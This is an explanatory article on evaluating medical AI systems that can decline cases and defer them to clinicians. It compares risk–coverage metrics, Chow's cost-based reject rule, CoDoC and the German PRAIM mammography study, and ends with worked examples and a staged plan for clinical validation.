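To rank many models, developers often reduce each curve to one number, the area under it (AURC). This is the average error rate across all coverages, so lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AURC gives far too much weight to a few errors made with high confidence. It proposes the AUGRC, which divides the errors among answered cases by the total number of cases instead of the number answered.

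The table compares the two measures for three invented models that each answered ten cases. Model A is the one described above.

| | Positions of the wrong answers (1 = most confident) | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 and 6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Model B | 1 and 10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Model C | 4, 5 and 6 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Models A and B make the same number of errors and separate right answers from wrong ones equally well (both have an AUROC of 0.5). But B's most confident answer is wrong, so its error rate starts at 100% and is still 33% after three cases. This makes its AURC twice A's. Model C makes more errors than B and separates them less well, yet the AURC ranks it above B. The AUGRC ranks A and B equally and C last.

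The AUGRC, which runs from 0 to 0.5, is the average share of all patients who get a wrong answer that the model should have declined to give. Traub and colleagues used both measures to rank 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image collections, and the top three differed between the measures on five.

The AURC gives the most confident errors extra weight because it divides by a small number of cases, not because those errors do more harm to patients. Once a clinic has set a threshold, nobody checks any of the answers above it, so the most confident errors are no more likely to be missed than the others above the threshold. In one example that Traub and colleagues examined, a few confident errors out of hundreds put the worse of two methods ahead, and the images involved were ambiguous or mislabeled. Mistakes in medical records could distort the AURC in the same way.

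AURC values from different papers may not be comparable either. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that its averaging method gives slightly higher values than some other definitions, and that pooling results from several test runs can change the AURC noticeably.

A hospital will use one threshold at a time, so it needs the error rate at the coverage it can manage, not either area. Researchers should choose that threshold on one group of patients and test it on another. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI models reading brain scans, warns that a threshold chosen after seeing the results gives only the best coverage in that sample, with no guarantee for new data.

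### One thousand patients

Suppose an AI and a group of clinicians each diagnose the same 1,000 patients. When both must answer every case, the AI makes 150 errors and the clinicians make 200. Each side may then decline the 200 cases it is least sure about.

| | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with forced answers | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Errors removed by declining 200 cases | 50 | 140 |
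| Errors among the answered cases | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

The AI leads by 5 percentage points when both sides must answer every case, but trails by 5 points when both answer 80% of cases. As in the earlier example of 100 patients, the ranking reverses because the clinicians are better at recognising their likely errors. If each side had declined 200 cases at random, the AI would have avoided about 30 errors and the clinicians about 40.

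If only the AI can decline cases, the comparison is 12.5% against 20%, and the AI's lead grows to 7.5 points. That result would be badly misleading, because the clinicians do better when both answer the same share of cases.

Equal coverage can also favour the AI. Suppose the AI's 200 declined cases contain 110 of its errors, while the clinicians' 200 contain only 60 of theirs. The error rates among answered cases are then 5% for the AI and 17.5% for the clinicians, and the AI's lead grows from 5 points to 12.5. Because the clinicians started with 50 more errors, they overtake the AI at this coverage only if their declined cases contain over 50 more errors than the AI's.

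The AI and the clinician will usually decline different patients, so the 800 cases they answer will differ. The comparison is still useful because it compares two ways of handling the same 1,000 patients, each of which leaves 200 for someone else. It becomes unfair if the 200 patients one side declines are much harder for the next doctor to diagnose than the other side's.

### When a handover is worth its cost

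Deferring or referring a case creates work for someone and delay for the patient. In 1970, Chow published the standard rule for when doing so is worthwhile.

Let *E* be the loss from an error and *H* the loss from a handover. Assume that a correct answer causes no loss and that a handover always settles the case. If *p* is the probability that the answer would be wrong, the expected loss is *p* × *E* from answering and *H* from handing over. Handing over is therefore better when *p* × *E* > *H*, or *p* > *H*/*E*.

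If an error is five times as bad as a handover, a model or doctor should hand over any case with more than a 20% chance of error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives this rule for a yes-or-no diagnosis. With the same 5-to-1 ratio, the model should answer "disease" when the probability of disease is above 80%, answer "no disease" when it is below 20%, and hand over everything in between. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a handover is worthwhile here only if it is less than half as bad as an error, because even a random guess is right half the time.

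In the first version of the 1,000-patient example, the AI's 200 handovers prevent 50 errors, so they are worthwhile if an error is more than four times as bad as a handover. The clinicians' 200 handovers prevent 140 errors, so they are worthwhile if an error is more than about 1.4 times as bad. The table shows the weighted total of errors and handovers for each policy, counting each handover as 1.

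| Cost of an error | AI answers all | AI hands over 200 | Clinicians answer all | Clinicians hand over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 300 | 200 | 260 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| 5 | 750 | 700 | 1,000 | 500 |

If each side uses the policy that minimizes its total harm from errors and handovers, the AI is the better choice when an error is less than about 2.2 times as bad as a handover. Above that ratio the clinicians are better, and for a serious disease the ratio is probably far higher. These totals leave out the cost of the first diagnosis, which may well be lower for the AI.

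The figures of 4 and 1.4 are averages over all 200 handovers, but the first cases a model hands over should be the ones it is most likely to get wrong. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's finding that each further handover prevents fewer errors than the last. Suppose the AI hands over its 200 cases in four batches of 50, which contain 20, 15, 9 and 6 errors, and one error is as bad as five handovers. Handing over all four batches prevents 50 errors, equivalent to 250 handovers, for a net gain of 50. Handing over only the first two prevents 35 errors, equivalent to 175 handovers, for a net gain of 75. The AI should stop after 100 cases, even though handing over all 200 is better than handing over none.

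Chow's rule also needs well-calibrated probabilities, because an overconfident model answers cases it should hand over. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer.

### When the handover doesn't settle the case

The doctor who receives the case can also be wrong. If 10% of handed-over cases still end in an error, the expected loss from a handover is *H* plus 0.1 × *E*. The model or doctor should then hand over only when the chance of error is greater than *H*/*E* plus 10 percentage points. If *E* is five times *H*, the threshold rises from 20% to 30%.

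In the example, 20 of the 200 cases each side hands over now end in an error. The AI's handovers prevent 30 errors instead of 50, so they are justified only if an error is more than 6.7 times as bad as a handover. For the clinicians, this threshold rises only from 1.4 to 1.7. Across all patients, including those handed over, there are 120 errors with the AI and 80 with the clinicians.

But the specialist's error rate may not be 10% for both sides. The clinicians were wrong about 70% of the cases they declined, so those patients may be hard for a specialist too. If the specialist got 30% of them wrong, the clinicians' route would also end in 120 errors and their advantage would disappear.

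Some evidence suggests that cases that are difficult for AI are also difficult for radiologists. A press release from RSNA, a society of radiologists, describes a mammogram study in which the AI was certain about only 38% of exams. Verboom, one of the researchers, says in AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was uncertain about. Researchers can find out how many errors remain only by following real patients after the AI hands its uncertain cases to radiologists.

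### Missed disease and false alarms

So far every error has counted equally, but sending home a patient with a heart attack is much worse than keeping a healthy one overnight. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, weights the two kinds of error separately, which leads to two thresholds.

Suppose a missed disease carries a loss of *M*, a false alarm a loss of *F*, and handing over the case a loss of *H*. If the patient's probability of disease is *q*, the average loss is *q* × *M* from clearing the patient and (1 − *q*) × *F* from diagnosing the disease. When the probabilities are accurate and correct answers carry no loss, the model should clear the patient if *q* is below *H*/*M*, diagnose the disease if *q* is above 1 − *H*/*F*, and hand over in between.

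Suppose missing a heart attack is as bad as 50 handovers to a doctor, and a false alarm is as bad as five. The model should then clear patients whose chance of a heart attack is below 2%, diagnose a heart attack when the chance is above 80%, and hand over the rest. A patient with a 10% chance would therefore see a doctor, but would be sent home if every error counted as five handovers.

A handover isn't always worthwhile. When Tortorella tried seven sets of penalties on a model that predicted diabetes in women, handing over cases was worthwhile in only three, those with the highest penalties for errors. In the most extreme of the three, the model handed over 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of those without it.

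An ordinary risk–coverage curve doesn't show this difference because it counts both kinds of error together. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports on a model that looks for abnormalities in images of the digestive tract. In one test, its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when it answered only the quarter of cases in which its confidence was highest. Most of the gain came from confidently recognising normal images. Specificity rose to 98.5%, but sensitivity was still only 61.1%, so the model missed almost four in ten of the abnormalities in the cases it answered. Separate curves for missed disease and false alarms would show such a weakness clearly.

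### Drawing a curve for clinicians

Researchers can ask clinicians to rate their confidence in each diagnosis, for example from 1 to 5, and use each rating as a threshold. This gives only a few points on the curve. One doctor's 4 may also be another's 3, so pooling ratings from many doctors can understate how well each doctor judges their own answers.

The other way is to let clinicians refer cases during the study. This is closer to their normal work, but it gives one point instead of a curve, and that point depends on how cautious the clinician is. Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers have the same problem. According to *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, medical students who dislike risk tend to choose "don't know" even when they have partial knowledge. Researchers could avoid differences in caution by asking every clinician to refer exactly 20 of 100 cases,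 so that they all answer the same share.

A search found no study that draws risk–coverage curves for an AI and clinicians on the same patients, though several come close. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* reports that physicians abstained more often on harder items, while the two models that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. The paper states that this was not a matched test of physicians and models, and it calls for risk–coverage curves. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) compares systems on both accuracy and coverage, but its "doctors" are language models.

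The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test on 200 radiology cases that recorded models' correct, wrong and "I don't know" answers alongside a human baseline. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), dermatologists and models rated their confidence out of five. The models' confidence in their first diagnosis averaged just over 4 and hardly changed between cases the dermatologists found easy and hard. The paper concludes that clinics should not use these models' confidence to decide which patients to refer.

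### Melanoma at eight German hospitals

*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) contains enough detail to calculate both curves, but no plot of either. Dermatologists at eight university hospitals examined patients with suspected melanoma and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. An AI called ADAE classified six photographs of each lesion, and the researchers sorted its confidence into five similar levels. Surgeons then removed every lesion, and a pathologist made the final diagnosis.

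The researchers used one hospital's patients to set the AI's threshold for calling a lesion melanoma. They tested it on 1,571 lesions from the other seven hospitals, including 653 melanomas. The table shows the error rates at each confidence level, calculated from the paper's results.

| Confidence levels answered | AI coverage | AI error rate | Dermatologists' coverage | Dermatologists' error rate |
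|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 15% | 1.7% | 27% | 10.6% |
| 4 and 5 | 41% | 4.3% | 64% | 14.5% |
| 3 to 5 | 61% | 6.6% | 91% | 19.1% |
| 2 to 5 | 85% | 15.5% | 98% | 20.5% |
| All | 100% | 22.3% | 100% | 21.1% |

When both answered every lesion, the AI made slightly more errors than the dermatologists. When each answered a little over 60% of lesions, the AI's error rate was less than half of the dermatologists'. The AI answered 960 lesions and the dermatologists 1,000, but even if the AI had answered another 40 and got them all wrong, its error rate would have been 10.3%, still well below the dermatologists' 14.5%. This is the reverse of the invented example, because the AI was better than the dermatologists at identifying its likely errors.

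The AI also had lower rates of both kinds of error at this coverage. Among the lesions it answered, it missed 4% of the melanomas, compared with 19% for the dermatologists, and raised false alarms on 9% of the non-melanomas, compared with 11%.

This is partly because the researchers had set the AI's threshold to catch most melanomas, which caused many false alarms. Of its 300 false alarms, 258 were in its two lowest confidence levels, so declining those cases removed most of them. The dermatologists' curve may make them look worse than they are, because it pools ratings from many doctors who may have used the scale differently. The dermatologists also knew that the lesion would be removed whatever they wrote, so a confident mistake would not have left a melanoma in place.

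The same results give a rough idea of what would happen if the AI handed the 611 lesions in its two lowest levels to the dermatologists. The dermatologists misdiagnosed 29% of those lesions, nearly three times the 10% assumed earlier. Even so, the AI and the dermatologists together would have made 240 errors, compared with 351 for the AI alone and 332 for the dermatologists alone.

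## Testing what happens to the patients the AI hands over

The estimate for the AI and dermatologists working together on melanoma uses the dermatologists' recorded diagnoses. It depends on the assumption that they would have made the same diagnoses if they had known that the AI was passing them its uncertain cases.

When an AI can defer, overall accuracy depends on the clinician as well as the AI. Suppose an AI answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 760 right, then hands the other 200 to a clinician who would get 900 right if they diagnosed all 1,000 alone. If the clinician gets 160 of the 200 right, the combined accuracy is 92%, better than the clinician's 90% alone. If the 200 are hard cases and the clinician gets only 100 right, it is 86%, which is worse. The AI's selective accuracy is 95% either way, so a study that reports only that figure can't show whether the combination does better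 than the clinician alone. Neither can a study that leaves out the handed-over patients, as the K Health study did.

### Combining stored answers

The easiest way to estimate the combined accuracy is to use old cases for which researchers already have a clinician's answer and the true diagnosis. They run the AI on each case, keep its answer if its confidence is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise use the clinician's answer. No clinician has to make a new diagnosis, and researchers can try hundreds of thresholds in an afternoon.

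Most tests of deferral have worked this way, according to Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They point out that this method assumes clinicians told that the AI has abstained will decide as if there were no AI. The stored answers came from clinicians who received no such message. Being told that the AI is unsure might make a doctor look harder, or doubt a diagnosis they would otherwise have made.

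The mammogram study by Leibig and colleagues, which found that the AI and a radiologist together beat the radiologist alone, was a simulation of this kind. At the two screening sites not used in training, the AI correctly cleared 63% of exams by itself.

Moving the thresholds changed who benefited. When the AI cleared 74% of exams, specificity rose by 2.5 percentage points but sensitivity did not improve. When it cleared 45%, sensitivity rose by 4.6 points and specificity fell by 0.8.

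Leibig and colleagues say they treated every confident AI answer as final so that they would not have to guess how radiologists would respond to it. Their data included only cancers that screening had found, so the simulation can't show what the AI would have done with cancers that both radiologists missed.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold depends only on how likely the AI is to be wrong, but the clinician may be even more likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of being right about a faint shadow on a chest X-ray, while radiologists have a 60% chance. For a possible broken rib, suppose the AI has a 90% chance and radiologists have a 98% chance. The AI should keep the shadow and hand over the rib, but a threshold of 80% would make it do the opposite.

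Learning to defer means training a model to choose whether the AI or the clinician should decide each case. In one common version, developers leave the diagnostic AI as it is and train a second model, called a rejector, to make this choice. They train it on past cases for which they have the AI's answer, the clinician's answer and the true diagnosis. They can also include a penalty for using the clinician's time, as in Chow's rule.

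Learning to defer has strong mathematical support but has been little tested with real doctors. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, note that researchers usually simulate the clinician's answers. Their study instead used real answers from radiologists who had read 324 chest X-rays both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. The ordinary version of learning to defer reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

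Sun and colleagues then gave the rejector a third choice, handing over the case along with the AI's opinion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases handed over. That would remove about two-thirds of the errors, which is surprisingly good because the rejector used only the name of the suspected condition and the AI's output, not the X-ray image. The dataset was small, and the researchers had to pool the radiologists' answers into one imaginary reader because different radiologists had read different images. The result needs repeating before a hospital relies on it.

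A separate rejector may not be necessary. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared learned deferral with handing over the cases in which the AI was most uncertain, and found the simpler approach promising.

### CoDoC

The best-known system of this type in medicine is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinicians), which Google and DeepMind researchers built. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and *Nature Medicine* published a later version in 2023. The figures below come from the preprint unless another source is named.

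CoDoC works with a diagnostic AI that a hospital has bought and can't alter. It needs three inputs for each past case and never uses the image, according to DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. The inputs are the AI's confidence score (from 0 for no disease to 1 for disease), the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis.

CoDoC uses these to work out whether the AI or the clinicians did better at each confidence score. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms, 100 of them have cancer, and the AI recalls everyone with a score above 0.6. Of the 1,000 women with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, 10 have cancer. The AI clears all 1,000, so it misses the ten cancers but raises no false alarms. The clinicians find seven of the ten cancers and recall 50 of the healthy women. Handing over this group would add 7 percentage points to overall sensitivity and lower overall specificity by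 about 0.5 points. CoDoC would hand it over unless its users had told it that a point of specificity was worth more than about 14 points of sensitivity.

With little data, there may be only one or two cancers near a given score, and a lucky guess by one radiologist could decide the rule. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores. It performed almost the same as Leibig's simpler search for the best thresholds on large datasets, but better when data were scarce.

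Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists read each exam and a third may settle disagreements. They counted any cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months, including cancers that appeared between screenings, so all the sensitivity figures look low.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% |
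| Two radiologists, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with the first radiologist, set to find more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with the first radiologist, set to reduce false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with the full team, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with the full team, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The AI alone was worse than the full team on both measures, but using it through CoDoC gave better results than the team alone. At the last setting, human readings also fell from 2.1 per exam to 0.7. The preprint and DeepMind both report a 25% fall in false alarms, although the rounded specificities in the table work out to about 20%.

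In a second test, on mammograms from New York, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% for the radiologists alone to 90.9% and kept sensitivity at 96.7%. It also roughly halved the number of exams the radiologists had to read. But the test set contained only about 30 women with cancer, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by about three points.

The tuberculosis results show when deferral can't help. The researchers used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, half to train CoDoC and half to test it. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems had judged who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC raised the specificity of three of the five AI systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, and needed roughly one human reading for every three or four patients.

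CoDoC did not improve the other two systems, which were the best of the five. Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether a better rule would have helped by training CoDoC directly on the test cases. Even then, there was almost no improvement. Both systems were clearly better than the radiologists overall, and no range of confidence scores contained enough patients for whom the radiologists were the better choice. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays doctors to review an AI's uncertain cases.

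These results all come from combining stored answers, and according to the preprint, only studies with working clinicians can measure the real gain. In a clinic, the radiologist would also know that CoDoC had handed them the case.

### Decision referral in German breast screening

PRAIM, a study of breast screening at 12 German sites, observed radiologists at work instead of using stored answers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI was a newer version of the one Leibig and colleagues tested, and its maker, Vara, employed some of the researchers.

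The AI sorted the exams into three groups:

- **Normal (57%).** The radiologist saw a "normal" tag in the worklist but still read the exam.
- **Unclassified (about 42%).** The AI gave no opinion, so these were the exams it deferred.
- **Safety net (1.5%).** The AI found the exam highly suspicious but said nothing at first. If the radiologist called the exam unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and asked for a second look.

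Two radiologists read every exam, as is usual in Germany. An exam went into the AI group if at least one radiologist used the AI's viewing software, and into the control group if neither did. The table shows the results before and after a statistical adjustment for differences between the groups.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
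| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers found, with a plausible range of 5.7% to 30.8%, and about the same recall rate.

### What PRAIM can attribute to the AI

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose the software for each exam, rather than having it assigned at random, and they could already see which exams the AI had tagged as normal. Some read the normal exams quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. The control group therefore had a larger share of suspicious exams than the AI group. Without the adjustment, this would make the AI look worse at finding cancer than it was.

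Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their planned analysis. The new analysis gave the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on the AI's tag and which radiologists read them.

By a rough calculation from the study's counts, if both groups had contained the same share of exams tagged normal and nothing else had changed, radiologists would have found about 6.9 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.6 in the control group. That is close to the published result. But they would have recalled about 47 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 36 in the control group, which is much worse for the AI than the published figures. The finding that recalls did not rise therefore depends heavily on the adjustment for who read the exams. That adjustment is sensible because radiologists differ in how readily they recall women, but relying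 on it makes the recall result less secure than the detection result.

The researchers also ran their analysis on a made-up comparison in which the AI could have had no effect. The estimated difference in detection was only 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the range of −9.9% to 11.6% is wide enough that a moderate bias is still possible.

The safety net most clearly shows the AI's own contribution. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women concerned turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. But radiologists also found 20 cancers among the exams in the AI group that the AI had tagged as normal.

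PRAIM provides much less evidence about deferral itself. Its main results combine the "normal" tags, the alerts and the deferred exams, so we can't tell from them whether radiologists judged the deferred exams better or worse than they would have without the AI. The AI also never replaced a radiologist. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving the "normal" exams unread would have kept most of the gain in detection and cut recalls by 15%, but this too is a simulated result.

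Finding more cancers also doesn't prove that women were better off. Ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form that may never cause harm, accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The researchers need two or three more years of follow-up to learn whether fewer cancers appear between screenings.

### When doctors know that the AI has abstained

Jabbour and colleagues directly tested the assumption behind the simulations. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, mostly hospital doctors but also some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The cases were 45 vignettes based on real patients admitted to hospital with acute respiratory failure. The researchers asked about three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Each case required three decisions, because a patient could have any combination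 of these conditions or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment.

Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI predicted the likelihood of each disease on a scale from 0 to 100. In three of those six, at least one of the predictions was usually wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see only the better ones. In place of a withheld prediction, the second group read "the model defers to you". Before starting, they had to confirm that this meant the AI might or might not believe the patient had the disease, and that they should make their own assessment.

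The researchers, not the AI, chose which 28 of the 135 predictions to withhold, using true diagnoses they already knew. The AI averaged about 10% accuracy on those 28. The table covers only the decisions that those 28 predictions affected.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
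| Patients treated for a disease they did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |

A simulation with stored answers would have predicted that withholding the AI's wrong predictions would return clinicians to their results without AI, shown in the first column. Withholding them did this for needless treatment but not for missed treatment. Clinicians missed 42 of every 100 needed treatments when the AI abstained, compared with 31 without AI. Chance would not easily explain that difference, but it could explain the overall fall from 62% to 55%.

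The comparison between the second and third columns is more reliable, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those groups at random. It suggests that hiding a wrong prediction prevents needless treatment but does little to prevent missed treatment, which was about as common either way. The no-AI cases always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference between them and the later cases.

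Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have read the AI's abstention as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed it was present. Or the diseases that still had scores on the screen may have come to mind more easily than the one without. If the AI gives the woman with chest pain a high score for muscle strain and abstains on a heart attack, her doctor may settle on the strain.

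The second explanation would not apply to an AI that abstains on the whole case, and an earlier experiment of that kind had a better result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to look for animals in photographs that an AI had deferred. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture. Adding the AI's uncertain guess made them less accurate. The participants were members of the public, so the result is weak evidence about doctors, but it suggests that the effect of abstention depends on the task and on what else people are shown.

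The study by Jabbour and colleagues has other limits. Its clinicians read vignettes in an online survey that took about 20 minutes, and they were not treating real patients. They had only a short introduction to the AI, and more practice might have taught them that a missing score gives no information about the patient. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools at work, the rate of missed treatment was only 2 percentage points higher when the AI abstained than with no AI, compared with 13 points among the 181 who had not. The researchers present this comparison as exploratory. The study was too small to test differences between subgroups, and the experienced users were also more likely to be older, male and physicians.

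Withholding predictions artificially probably made the AI look better than a real one would. The researchers had the answers, so they could pick out wrong predictions to withhold, and only about 11% of those they withheld were correct. A real AI has to rely on something like its own confidence, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. But the method let the researchers study how clinicians respond to abstention without also testing how well an AI chooses when to abstain.

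### Harder cases and the time they take

If an AI keeps the easy cases, the clinician's remaining cases will be harder on average, as they were for the dermatologists in the melanoma study. The wildlife pictures are a more extreme example. Volunteers who had labelled the full collection were right about 96% of the time, but the people in the experiment were right on only about 58% of the deferred pictures when they had no message. This gap exaggerates the effect, because the two groups were different people and the researchers had picked the deferred pictures so that the AI was wrong on about half of them. But people also tended to fail where the AI did. Without seeing its answer, they were correct on 66% of the deferred pictures that the AI would have got right and 51%, about chance, of those it would have got wrong.

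Harder cases also take longer. In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues reported that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal, 30 seconds on unclassified exams and 99 seconds on safety-net exams, which often included a second look. A few exams that took much longer than the rest raised the averages to 39 seconds for normal exams and 67 seconds for all the others.

So a fall in the number of cases overstates the time saved. In the AI group, 59% of exams had a "normal" tag. If radiologists had stopped reading those exams, they would have saved about 46% of their reading time, judging by those averages. This estimate is uncertain, since radiologists may have read the tagged exams faster because of the tag. The study could not measure reading times in the control group, so it can't show how long the same exams would have taken without AI.

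Other estimates of time saved also come from simulations. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google model on mammograms from the UK's National Health Service and calculated that replacing the second radiologist with the model would cut reading time by 32%. In that design the first radiologist still reads every exam, so the estimate doesn't show how long it would take to read the cases an AI defers.

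The mix of diseases changes too. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods handed over roughly 10% of all cases, they handed over 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. At those rates, if 30 of 1,000 patients had a collapsed lung, a doctor would receive about 100 patients, including 11 to 14 of the 30. Collapsed lung would be about four times as common among the doctor's patients as among all patients.

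The mix of patients the AI hands over could affect the doctor's judgement. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people without special training to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into two types. When most of the pictures were of one type, people made more mistakes on that type than when the two were evenly mixed. They seem to have expected a more even split and begun to doubt correct answers. Doctors may not react this way, and other research has also found that people searching for something rare tend to miss it. Either way, a clinician's accuracy on an ordinary mix of patients may not carry over to the mix an AI sends them.

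Handed-over cases may also arrive in bunches. Suppose an eye clinic has specialist time for 20 handed-over patients a day and its AI hands over 80 in a five-day week. If 16 arrive each day, nobody waits. If 36 arrive on Monday and 11 on each of the other days, 16 patients are still waiting at the end of Monday and seven at the end of Tuesday. The specialists may also rush on Monday, when they have more hard cases to read than on any other day.

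A new camera or an outbreak of an unfamiliar infection could cause such a surge by making the AI uncertain about many patients at once. When researchers ran the Google model at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect patients' care, the data differed enough from the earlier mammograms that they had to reset its threshold. A similar shift could suddenly change how many patients a deferring AI hands over. None of these studies measured how long handed-over patients waited or whether doctors made more mistakes on busy days. Simulations that combine stored answers can't measure either, because stored answers are always available immediately.

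## Deciding whether the evidence supports clinical use

Even if an AI beats clinicians in a comparison that lets both decline cases, a hospital still doesn't know how the AI will do on its own patients, how its doctors will respond, or whether anyone will be healthier as a result. It can find out in four stages, leaving the riskier ones until last. It first tests the AI on old records, then runs it alongside normal care without showing doctors its output, then uses it under supervision, and finally runs a trial comparing patients' health with and without it.

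DiMe, a digital medicine society, and the American Medical Association warn in a report that AI's specialist-level results on defined tasks do not consistently hold in real clinical settings. They estimate that about 60% of AI pilots never reach sustained use, though pilots can also fail for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as cost.

### What to measure at each stage

At every stage, the hospital should ask for the AI's coverage, its serious misses among the cases it answered, what happened to the patients it deferred, and how these differ between patient groups.

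| Stage | Coverage | Serious misses among answered cases | Deferred patients | Patient groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | Share of the hospital's own cases answered | Answers that later visits or tests contradict | How often the hospital's doctors diagnosed them correctly | Coverage and misses by age, sex, skin colour and language |
| Silent running | Daily share answered, including on the worst day | Patients the AI would have cleared who turn out to be ill | Whether the clinic has enough staff to see them | Whether some groups have more unreadable images or missing records |
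| Supervised use | Share answered once staff and patients use the AI | Errors the supervisor caught, plus those found later | How long they waited and whether they were seen at all | Who gives up or can't use the system |
| Outcome trial | Share answered among everyone enrolled | Serious harm with and without the AI | Their health, compared with similar patients who had normal care | Whether any group does worse with the AI |

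Testing an AI on old records is cheap and puts nobody at risk, but the records include results only from follow-up that someone ordered. If a doctor wrongly sent a patient home and another hospital found the heart attack, the first hospital's records may list the patient as healthy. A study using those records would then count the same mistake by an AI as a correct answer.

Silent running tests the AI on current patients and equipment without showing staff its output. Researchers used it to discover that Google's mammogram model needed a new threshold at 12 NHS sites. But it can't show how staff would react to the output, so it would not have revealed that clinicians missed more treatments when an AI abstained.

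Under supervision, a clinician checks the AI's answer before it can do harm. The hospital should count every serious mistake the clinician catches as an error by the AI. If supervisors catch 12 serious mistakes among 1,000 patients and nobody is harmed, the AI would still have made those 12 mistakes working alone.

A randomized trial assigns patients or clinics to care with or without the AI. Running the AI in the comparison group too, without acting on its output, would let researchers identify the patients it would have deferred and compare them with those it did defer in the AI group.

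Such trials have to be large because serious harm is uncommon. If a wrong or late diagnosis seriously harms 1% of patients, and the AI would cut that to 0.5%, a trial would need roughly 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

### What a small study can't rule out

A small study may find no serious misses by chance, even if the AI sometimes makes them. If the AI makes a serious miss in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately 3/*n*.

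| Answered cases without a serious miss | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 76 | 3.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
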